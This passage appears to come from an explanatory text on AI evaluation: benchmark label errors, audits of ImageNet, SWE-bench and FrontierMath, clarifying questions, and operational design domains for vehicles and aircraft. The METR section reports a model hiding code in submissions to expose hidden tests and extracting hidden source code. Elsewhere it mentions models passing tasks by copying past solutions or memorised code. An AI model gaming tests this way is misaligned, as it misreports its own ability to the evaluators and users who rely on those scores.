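All these methods turn uncertainty into a number. An evaluator could instead add a third verdict, "undetermined", for outputs that the available evidence cannot show to be correct or wrong. This describes the undecidable ultrasound scan better than a forced choice does. It differs from a system's decision to reject an input because the evaluator withholds judgment after the system has answered.

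Developers could use the "undetermined" verdict to excuse errors. In the 100-item test, if the developer of Model S marks all 20 split items as undetermined and drops them, the model's score rises from 94% to 100%, while Model C's falls to 74/80, or 92.5%. Model S would still score 100% if it had given absurd answers to all 20. The developer would also have a reason to look for disagreement wherever the model had done badly. Asking more annotators would make disagreement easier to find, since someone may mislabel even a clear photograph.

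Part of the objection disappears if the verdict applies to each answer rather than to the whole item. A model should get "undetermined" only for an answer that has real support, and "failure" for any other answer to the same item. The tumour outline that included the scalp, for example, would still be a failure. When a sentence has two legitimate readings, both labels should count as correct. "Undetermined" is for cases in which a fact exists but nobody has established it, or in which the specification does not define which answer is required.

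Developers should also set the rule before they see any outputs, including how many annotators to ask and how much support an answer needs. They can then report the undetermined answers instead of dropping them. If all the answers to the split items are undetermined, Model S's score lies between 80% and 100% and Model C's between 74% and 94%, depending on how many of those answers are counted as correct. The ranges overlap, but the report would also show that Model C made six definite errors and Model S made none, a difference that two scores of 94% would not show.

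A system can fail its specification even when the correct diagnosis is unknown. Nobody could say which diagnosis was right for the photograph that might have shown melanoma, so "undetermined" would be a fair verdict on the classifier's answer of "haemangioma". But if the specification also required the system to list any dangerous condition with at least 20% support, the classifier would have failed by omitting melanoma, which had 27%, whatever the patient turned out to have.

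The strongest remaining worry is that developers, who usually hire the annotators and write the rules, could set the required support low enough to excuse many errors. Majority labels leave developers much of the same discretion, since they still choose the annotators and decide how to break ties. Majority labels also let the developer of Model C hide six clear mistakes behind a respectable score. Publishing the individual votes would let outsiders apply a different threshold and see how many excused errors would then count as failures.

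## Counted errors that turned out to be faults in the test

Many tests have one reference answer for each item and no record of individual votes. If a model gives a different answer, someone has to examine the item to find out whether the model was wrong. Researchers and companies have audited several well-known tests this way, and in some, about half of the counted errors came from faults in the test.

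### How an audit works

An auditor gives experts the items that a model was marked wrong on. Ideally, the experts first answer each item themselves without seeing the reference answer or the model's answer, because a reviewer who knows that the model said "bagel" may be quicker to see a bagel in a picture of dough. The experts then compare both answers with their own and decide what went wrong.

When an answer is marked wrong, the model may have made an error. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. In other cases, the reference answer is wrong. In one arithmetic item from the same study, a person has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how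 many bags there are, but the reference answer is 2.

An item can also have several acceptable answers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph labelled "tape player" that a model had called "cassette", and accepts both answers. Other questions have no right answer because they are unclear or contradictory. Vendrow and colleagues found a word problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty, and a question about a curve that left out the curve's equations.

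The auditor's next step depends on the fault. Correcting a wrong reference answer, or accepting an additional one, gives the model credit for an answer that had been marked wrong. The auditor usually has to remove a contradictory question, which also takes credit away from any model that happened to match its reference answer.

### The ImageNet audits

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers used for more than a decade to measure progress in image recognition. Each photograph has a single label, and a classifier gets credit if it chooses that label from 1,000 classes. But a photograph of a desk may also show a monitor and a mouse, and all three are ImageNet classes.

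Vasudevan and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to correct the labels. Beyer and colleagues (2020) used the predictions of 19 models to find labels that might be missing, and asked crowd workers to review the predictions of the best six. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, had crowd workers check them, and found a label error rate of 5.83%. Shankar and colleagues had experts review the predictions of 70 models on 20,000 images and found that about a fifth of the images had more than one valid label. These projects show how often the labels were wrong or incomplete, whereas Vasudevan and colleagues set out to measure what share of a model's counted errors are still judged to be errors after review.

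ViT-3B, a large Google model, missed the original label on 10.5% of ImageNet's test images. With Shankar's improved labels, its error rate was only 3.7%, or 676 images. Five reviewers examined all 676. In 221 cases, the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it. Each reviewer rated these answers separately, and the group then discussed every image on which they did not all agree. They decided that in 140 of the 221 cases, the model's answer was correct or the original label was wrong.

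The reviewers then re-examined the other 536 errors, including many that Shankar's experts had already judged wrong, and dropped another 158. Of the 676 counted errors, 378 (56%) remained, an error rate of 2.1%. The results were similar for a second model, Greedy Soups, and for a newer set of test images called ImageNetV2.

| Errors reviewed | Number reviewed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| All of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNet | 676 | 378 (56%) |
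| Sample of ViT-3B's errors on ImageNetV2 | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| Greedy Soups' new, unreviewed answers on ImageNet | 198 | 106 (54%) |

The 298 dropped errors, which are the other 44% of ViT-3B's original errors, include some on images that the reviewers found unclear. That does not show that the model was right about those images, so Vasudevan and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the dropped errors "were determined to be correct".

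The review was also not blind. The reviewers were the researchers, and their screen showed the model's answer, its confidence and the existing labels next to the image. This probably made them more willing to accept the model's answer, although it also helped them find evidence they would have missed. For example, the model had classified a yellow car as a taxi when only the colour suggested it. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car model and style of number plate.

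The reviewers classed about 41% of the errors that survived the audit as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle is one example. They collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major errors into a small test on which a future model should be able to score 100%. The audit roughly halved the error rate, but it also identified failures that were not due to the labels.

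### Hidden tests for computer code

An automated coding test checks a model's code by running other programs, called unit tests, instead of comparing the code with a label. In SWE-bench, published in 2023, a model receives the description of a real problem in an open-source program and must change the code to fix it. The model never sees the unit tests and gets credit only if they all pass, so they serve as both the reference answer and the comparison rule. Programmers wrote them to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works equally well may fail them.

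OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

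The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a unit test that required a detail missing from the description. One task was to add support for type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it expects, to a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests loaded a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that gave the function another name failed before the tests checked what it did. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests covered three, because the programmers who repaired the function had fixed all three at once.

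The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble solving them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not check the other 362. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

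OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 faulty tasks that the audit considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. The pass was evidence of what was in its training data, so the fault in the test could produce false passes as well as false failures.

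OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

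This audit started from the whole set of public tasks, so it could also find tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers judged inadequate testing, which lets an incomplete repair pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. The figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

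The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. If the engineers' count of 249 is right, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes could be incomplete repairs that the tests failed to catch, and others may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

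OpenAI sells models that people judge by these benchmarks, so it has a reason to attribute failures to the tests. But it also reported that its own model had passed tasks with the help of memorised information, and it criticised a benchmark it had helped create. Publishing a verdict for every audited task would let others check the classification.

### Mathematics and older language-model tests

FrontierMath contains difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before its release. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had experts review a random sample again, and about one in 20 of the sampled problems needed correction.

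That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human reviewers had checked the results, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), said that the new version showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Part of any such increase comes from the corrections to the test, since a model could now get credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong.

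The first estimate came from a random sample, so choosing only difficult cases cannot explain why it was low. More likely, the reviewers missed most of the errors. Long proofs are hard to check, and a reviewer who finds the official solution plausible may not repeat every step. A second expert's opinion is therefore weaker evidence about the answer to a difficult problem than about the label of a photograph. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason for outside checks.

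Simple questions also contain errors. Vendrow and colleagues at MIT examined 15 older benchmarks that developers had mostly stopped using because models already scored so well on them. Developers commonly assumed that the last few errors came from bad labels. To test this, they gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every item that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answers, removed bad questions and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

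The questions removed as faulty included two of 270 high-school mathematics questions, 26 of 300 primary-school word problems and 352 of 600 questions about photographs. One of the photograph questions asked whether a baby had socks on, which couldn't be determined from the picture. For most of the 15 benchmarks, faults in the test explained more than half of the models' counted errors.

But on most of the cleaned tests, none of the models available in January 2025 answered every question correctly. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Developers who dismissed the last 5% of errors as bad labels would have missed this weakness.

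### When the rule for cheating decides the score

An output can pass every check and still break the rules of the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to decide how to count such outputs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

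GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon using three rules for handling these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
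|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's outputs were the same in all three calculations, but the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. Time horizons are especially sensitive to the rule for counting cheating attempts because they depend heavily on a small number of long tasks. When METR left out those attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do.

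METR's standard rule makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a model can do the work, since a copied answer is no use to someone who needs new software. However, a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. The task specification may also be partly at fault. METR thinks prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and if the instructions did not clearly prohibit a shortcut, it is harder to say that the model broke them.

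METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Requests that need a clarifying question

Sometimes the best response to an unclear request is to ask what the person meant. Suppose someone tells an assistant to "delete the old backups" and has two sets, one from last year and one from last month. Deleting either could be a mistake that a short question would prevent.

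Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the assistant is to guess correctly, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much of a nuisance the question is. Let p be the probability of the likeliest meaning. Suppose the right action is worth 1, a wrong action is worth w, and asking costs c but then leads to the right action. The assistant should ask if:

p + (1 − p) × w < 1 − c

Suppose a correct action is worth 1, a wrong action is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the probability p that the assistant's guess is right is 0.6, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If p is 0.95, guessing is worth 0.95 and the question is an unnecessary interruption. But if a wrong deletion is worth −5 because nobody can undo it, guessing is worth only 0.70 even when p is 0.95, so the assistant should ask.

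Many tests give a model no credit for asking for clarification or pointing out a flaw in the problem, but they do give credit for a lucky guess at what the test's creator intended. Under FrontierMath's instructions, a model gets zero points if it doesn't submit an answer, so a model that correctly points out a contradiction in a problem scores the same as one that makes a mistake. In SWE-bench, the model must produce a code change, which is graded only by hidden tests. A model that asked what to name the new function would fail, while one that guessed "get_annotation" could pass.

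Platinum benchmarks avoid this by leaving out ambiguous questions. That makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, but a perfect score does not show whether a model would notice an ambiguous request. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, comes closer to testing this because it includes questions that the passage does not answer and gives models credit for declining to answer them. Vendrow and colleagues found that many of these questions were confusing or made no sense. One was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowd worker wrote by changing "is" to "isn't" in an ordinary question.

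Declining to answer is also different from asking a useful question. To score a clarifying question properly, a test needs a person or program to reply to it, so that the evaluator can see whether the reply leads to the right result. The test also needs clear requests mixed in with the ambiguous ones, because otherwise an assistant that always asked a question would get full marks.

The test's creators must also check whether the model could have found the answer for itself. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code because the surrounding code often clarifies a vague description. For example, if the description doesn't specify a naming style but every file in the project uses the same one, the task isn't ambiguous, and an assistant can find the answer by reading the code instead of asking.

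### Test images made by a computer

Software testers can use programs called test input generators to look for a classifier's mistakes. A generator starts from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, and changes it until the classifier gives a different answer. It then reports a failure, on the assumption that the changed image still shows a 5. This assumption is used in place of an annotator's label, but the changed image may show a different digit or no digit at all.

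Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked how often this happens. They used five generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit dataset, always starting from a 5. For ImageNet, four of the generators produced 20 images each, starting from a pizza. Two people looked at each image and chose a class or said that the image did not belong to the dataset. The study involved 220 people.

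Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They also ran two automated validators, which judge an image by how well a neural network trained on the classifier's training images can reconstruct it. Such a network usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. The table shows averages across the generators, and the automated column also averages across both validators.

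| Images | Valid according to the validators | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept the expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 78% | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 75% | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 88% | 93% |

Overall, the automated validators accepted 84% of the images. The more serious problem was that many images no longer matched their label. People judged 90% of the house-number images from a generator called Sinvad to be valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. One looked like a 1. If a classifier labels an image as a 1 and people also read it as a 1, the classifier is right, but the generator reports a failure. Across all five generators, only about a third of the house-number images that the two people agreed about were both valid and still a 5.

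The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they checked whether an image resembled the training images rather than whether a person could recognize it. The generator DeepXplore changed the plain black background of some handwritten digits. People could still read most of them, but the validators rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's digits because the training images contained nothing similar. On ImageNet, by contrast, the validators accepted every image, including some that people saw as a meaningless jumble of objects.

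These percentages exclude images whose validity the two people disagreed about. For house numbers, that was about a quarter to a third of the images, depending on the generator, and some may have been truly ambiguous. The study also used only one starting class for each dataset, so other digits or objects might give different results. Limiting how far a generator may change an image can help preserve its label, and that limit can be based on human perception.

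### Does auditing only the misses inflate scores?

If auditors look only at a model's counted errors, their corrections can raise its score but not lower it. Any mistake the model shares with the reference answer stays hidden, as it would in the retinopathy images that specialists did not review. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed a mislabeled image if every model they evaluated had given the same wrong label.

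In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, the reference answer is wrong on 40. The model answers 900 of the 960 sound items correctly. On the 40 faulty items, it gives the true answer 25 times, the faulty reference answer 10 times and another wrong answer 5 times.

| | Correct answers counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 900 + 10 | 91.0% |
| After an audit of the misses | 900 + 10 + 25 | 93.5% |
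| True score | 900 + 25 | 92.5% |

The original score was too low by 1.5 percentage points and the audited score is too high by 1, so in this example the audit brings the score closer to the truth. If the model had instead repeated 25 faulty answers and given the true answer ten times, the original score would have been 92.5%, the true score 91% and the audited score 93.5%, so the audit would have moved the score further from the truth. An audit is more likely to do this when the model learned from the same mistaken labels that appear in the test.

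Using several models helps because one model's disagreement is enough to reveal a mistake in the reference. Vendrow and colleagues chose items this way, but they call their count of faults a lower bound because all the models might share a mistake. That concern is realistic, since Vasudevan and colleagues cite research showing that different ImageNet models agree more than they would if their mistakes were independent.

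A better check is to audit some of the passes too. In the example, the model has 910 counted passes, ten of them false. Experts who reviewed a random sample of 200 passes would find about two false ones on average and could use that rate to adjust the score. But they would have about an 8% chance of finding none, so a sample without false passes would not prove that the full set has none. Mixing passes and misses also helps keep the review blind, because the experts can no longer assume that every item was marked wrong.

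Reviewing only one model's errors can skew a comparison, because that model gets credit for unusual correct answers while a rival's unusual correct answers still count as errors. After Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed ViT-3B's errors, its accuracy was 97.9% and Greedy Soups' was 98.1%. When they also reviewed the new answers from Greedy Soups, its accuracy rose to 98.6%, widening the gap between the models from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

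An audit of the misses is still enough to judge particular errors. Checking the passes would not change the fact that the pieces of dough were not a jigsaw puzzle, or that the programmer who chose a different function name had repaired the program. Auditors who have reviewed only the misses can report how many of the counted errors they confirmed, but they should treat the revised overall score as an upper estimate until someone has also checked the passes.

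## Drawing the boundary of the domain in which a model must be right

Auditors can confirm that a model's answer was wrong, but the answer counts as a failure only if the input was inside the operational design domain (ODD) that the developers declared. If the declaration is vague, the developers can later call almost any embarrassing input out of domain. Even a precise declaration may put the boundary in the wrong place.

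### How engineers write a domain down

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, quote the 2021 edition, which defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on the environment, location or time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The domain depends on what the designers intended, so if they never planned for snow, snow is outside it even if the car copes well.

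ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to write an operational design domain (ODD) for an automated vehicle. It sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in place, including junctions, lanes, road surfaces, traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each category has subcategories, so a developer can set one limit for rain and another for snow.

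The developer then includes, excludes or sets conditions on each attribute. A definition might include motorways, exclude snow, and allow rain only in daylight and only up to 5 millimetres an hour. ISO asks for objective boundaries. Engineers could disagree about whether rain was "heavy", but they can measure whether it exceeded 5 millimetres an hour with a rain gauge.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will have to drive. Suppose a city wants shuttle buses that run all year, and a manufacturer offers one designed for dry and wet roads but not for snow. Snowy roads are part of the target domain but outside the shuttle's ODD, so someone has to decide what the shuttle does when it starts snowing. The standard is not entirely clear about which domain should be larger. ISO expects the target domain to be larger in many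 cases, which is realistic for products on sale, but it also describes the target domain as a requirement that the ODD should meet in full, which is what the city would want.

ISO accepts that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a vehicle may meet, and it calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its domain. Developers also need to test outside the boundary, to check that nobody can use the system where it was not meant to work. Only a vehicle at level 5, the highest level of automation, would have no boundary. It could drive anywhere, so its maker could never excuse an error by calling the input out of domain.

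### From the whole aircraft to one model

Each layer of an aircraft's design has its own ODD, and Kaakai and colleagues describe how engineers derive one from another. The engineers begin with the operational domain of the whole aircraft, which covers all the conditions they can foresee it operating in. They then allocate some or all of this domain to a subsystem, then to a machine learning component, and finally to the model inside the component. The component also contains the ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

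Kaakai and colleagues define each domain by parameters and their admissible ranges, sometimes adding how often each value occurs. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature or the brightness of a camera image. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude or pitch. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails or a control surface is damaged. ISO 34503 leaves such internal matters to an annex, so an automotive ODD could omit them.

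The limits for one part of a system often follow from the limits for another. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a component that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes can slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared, and the component must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes, which leaves the component 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign.

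At 40 knots, the aircraft would need 97 metres to stop, so even an instant detection at 85 metres would come too late. Taxiing speed therefore belongs in the component's domain, although a single image of a sign doesn't show how fast the aircraft is moving.

### Classifying points in the take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues' take-off component uses only two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). The designers gave the component a wider domain than the model because they had too little training data for take-offs below sea level.

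| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Component, if it must serve cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

A point well inside a domain is nominal if its data are correct. An edge case has one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has two or more. The formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case too, but the examples all have two. An outlier lies outside the domain. Some corners are outliers because they cannot occur. For instance, an aircraft cannot be about to take off from a standstill at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.

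Inliers and novelties both look like nominal points. An inlier is a point that an error, such as a mistake with units, has moved into the domain. A novelty satisfies every declared parameter but should have been excluded, and one more declared parameter would have excluded it. The table shows how these categories apply to the model, with the effects and requirements that Kaakai and colleagues assign to them.

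| Input | Category | Possible effect | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Nominal | Poor performance on particular inputs or in small regions | The model must respond correctly, including to points it never saw in training |
| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Malfunction | The model must respond correctly |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Malfunction | The model must not receive it, but the component must handle it |
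| Mach 0.5 at 5,000 ft | Outlier | Malfunction | The component must not receive it, and the subsystem around it must handle it |
| Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude is 20,000 ft | Inlier | Incorrect response or malfunction | Developers must keep such data out of training |
| Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Novelty | Incorrect response or malfunction | Developers must keep such data out of training |

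A point can belong to different categories at different layers. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, because the component's domain extends below sea level. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component. The component might handle that point by passing it to a conventional program. If it passes the point to the model instead and returns a wrong answer, the component has failed, although the model was never required to be right there. A description of an input as "out of domain" therefore needs to specify whether it means the model's domain or the component's.

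Mach 0.5 is an outlier for the component only if the domain's boundary is drawn correctly, and the designers may have forgotten the cargo aircraft. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to study outliers from real flights as possible evidence that the domain is too small. If the engineers extend the domain, some outliers become nominal points that the model must handle.

Faulty inputs that fall within the normal range need a different kind of protection. If a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the altitude looks normal and the model produces an output for the wrong height. Checking the value against a second sensor can reveal the error if that sensor's reading does not pass through the same faulty calculation.

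### The problem of a parameter nobody declared

Novelty is harder to handle because the recorded values can all be accurate. In the take-off example, the designers declared altitude and Mach number but ignored air temperature. The speed of sound is higher in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. A model trained on flights in cool air may therefore respond to a given altitude and Mach number in a way that was right in cool air but is wrong in warm air.

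A little notation shows why such a point is so hard to detect. Let x stand for the declared parameters, altitude and Mach number, and let t stand for temperature. The right response is g(x, t), which depends on both. If every training flight took place at temperature t₀, the best the model can do is learn

f(x) = g(x, t₀)

On a day with temperature t₁, the right response is g(x, t₁), which may differ from the right response at t₀ even though x is the same. Anything that takes only x as input, whether the model or a safety check, cannot distinguish the two days. Collecting data from more flights at t₀ would not help.

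Kaakai and colleagues' illustration uses unrealistic numbers. It compares Mach 0.3 in operation with Mach 0.225 in the training conditions, both at 14,000 feet. For temperature alone to cause that difference at a fixed airspeed, the air would have to be about 200 °C warmer at Mach 0.225. A more plausible rise of 30 °C would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.284. The logic still holds, but whether a shift that small matters depends on how much the right response changes with temperature.

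The earlier ultrasound image with an implant could be a novelty too. Suppose the developers declared the type of scanner and the patient's age range, but never thought about implants. An image from a 50-year-old with an implant then satisfies every declared condition, even though the developers would probably have excluded it if asked.

The requirement to keep novelties out of the training data is hard to check, because developers would need to know which parameter was missing to find them. If they knew that, they would normally have declared it. Kaakai and colleagues make a similar point about operation, where novelties may be undetectable from the inputs. Engineers can sometimes catch the consequences instead, for example by rejecting a response outside the range that is safe for the aircraft, but this misses wrong responses within that range.

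The main defence is therefore to search for missing parameters while designing the system, and to keep searching during tests and real flights. Once the engineers discover that temperature matters, they can either add warm-air flights to the training data and require the model to handle them, or exclude warm air from the domain. A warm-air point is nominal under the first option and an outlier under the second.

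### Gaps in the data and gaps in the learning

Hodge and colleagues place the three traffic signs described earlier on a map. W is everything the system could encounter in the world, C is the ODD within it, and M is the part of C that the model represents adequately. The Chinese sign is outside C, and the rare European sign is inside C but outside M. The sign that the model failed to learn is inside M, in one of the regions labelled B.

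The right repair depends on where in the map an input falls. Engineers can collect more examples for the gap between C and M, and change the model or the training procedure for B. For inputs outside C, they need a way to recognise that the system has left its domain. But the map has no separate place for novelties, because anyone using it has to assume that C was drawn correctly. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the warm-air flight would appear to be inside C, and perhaps inside M as well.

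Inliers are also hard to classify. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit, so a hot day of 30 °C looks like a day just below freezing. They list this among the causes of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. But here the right answer for an input of "30" does change, because the number now describes a different temperature. An engineer who assumed an ordinary covariate shift might collect more data on cold days, when the solution is to convert the units.

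Training data can also extend beyond the domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an operational design domain (ODD) for a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the weather must be clear, it must be daytime, and the aircraft must be inside a cone-shaped region leading to exactly one runway. The cone stretches from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and has limits on five angles, including roll, which can be no more than 10 degrees either way.

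Dario and colleagues compared a public training set with this cone and found that 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) were inside it. They checked only the aircraft's position and orientation because the dataset did not record the weather, so the share that met every condition could be lower. They removed the other 4,344 images before training. They could instead have widened the domain to keep those images, but the model would then have had to be right on landings that nobody had planned to support.

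Because of such mismatches, an image can resemble the training data and still be out of domain. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD in their diagram, since developers are supposed to collect data that represent the domain, but acknowledge that it need not lie entirely inside. They also separate both from the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. Two models trained for the same ODD can have different scopes, so the scope cannot define what a model had to get right; under that definition, no model could ever fail.

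### How detailed a domain can be

Abrecht and colleagues argue that declaring more parameters to prevent novelties soon becomes impossible for a system that drives on public roads. A description of a junction can list its lanes, signs and traffic, but to cover what a camera records, it would also need the lighting and the colour and texture of every object. At the level of individual pixels, the number of combinations is practically infinite. An ODD can therefore only be a coarse description, and developers have to rely on varied recordings to supply the details they did not specify.

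The world also changes after the operational design domain (ODD) is written. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which the creators of many datasets did not anticipate. A model trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. If the ODD was "city streets with normal traffic", scooters entered the domain when people started riding them, even though nobody had edited the document.

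Dario and colleagues point out that developers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions or the task. A complete specification of the domain may then be as hard to write as the program they were trying to avoid writing. Not every boundary is arbitrary, though, since speed and altitude are easy to specify even if the appearance of a runway is not.

Engineers also have to show that their data cover the domain they declared. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects complete coverage of a component's ODD, with proof that no critical gaps exist. The data needed grow quickly with the number of parameters. If engineers divide each parameter's range into ten intervals, the two parameters of the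 take-off example produce 100 combinations, but the six parameters of the landing cone produce a million. Even if each of the 7,868 suitable images fell into a different combination, less than 0.8% of the combinations would be covered. Engineers may not need an image for every combination if they can show that the model behaves similarly in neighbouring ones.

Adding parameters therefore makes the boundary more exact but coverage harder to prove. Teams can reasonably choose different levels of detail for the same task. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a study of how to specify such domains, gives a more detailed ODD for an aircraft collision-avoidance system than earlier ones for the same use. The extra detail could expose a missing condition, but it does not by itself show that the parameters are the right ones.

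Ranges also say nothing about how often each condition occurs. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × P(x)

Here 1_f(x) is 1 if the model is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability of encountering x. Suppose a model's domain includes both daytime and night-time images, and the model is wrong on 1% of the daytime images and 5% of the night-time ones. Its failure rate is 1.4% if a tenth of the images it receives are night-time images, but 3% if half are. The model and the boundary are the same in both cases, so a developer who promises a failure rate also has to state the expected mix of conditions.

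The warning system for "No Entry" signs depends on such an assumption, because its safety target is based on an average of two signs per flight. If an airline's aircraft passed six signs per flight, the component's miss rate per sign would have to be a third as high to keep the same level of risk, even if every sign was inside the declared domain.

### Using human perception as the boundary

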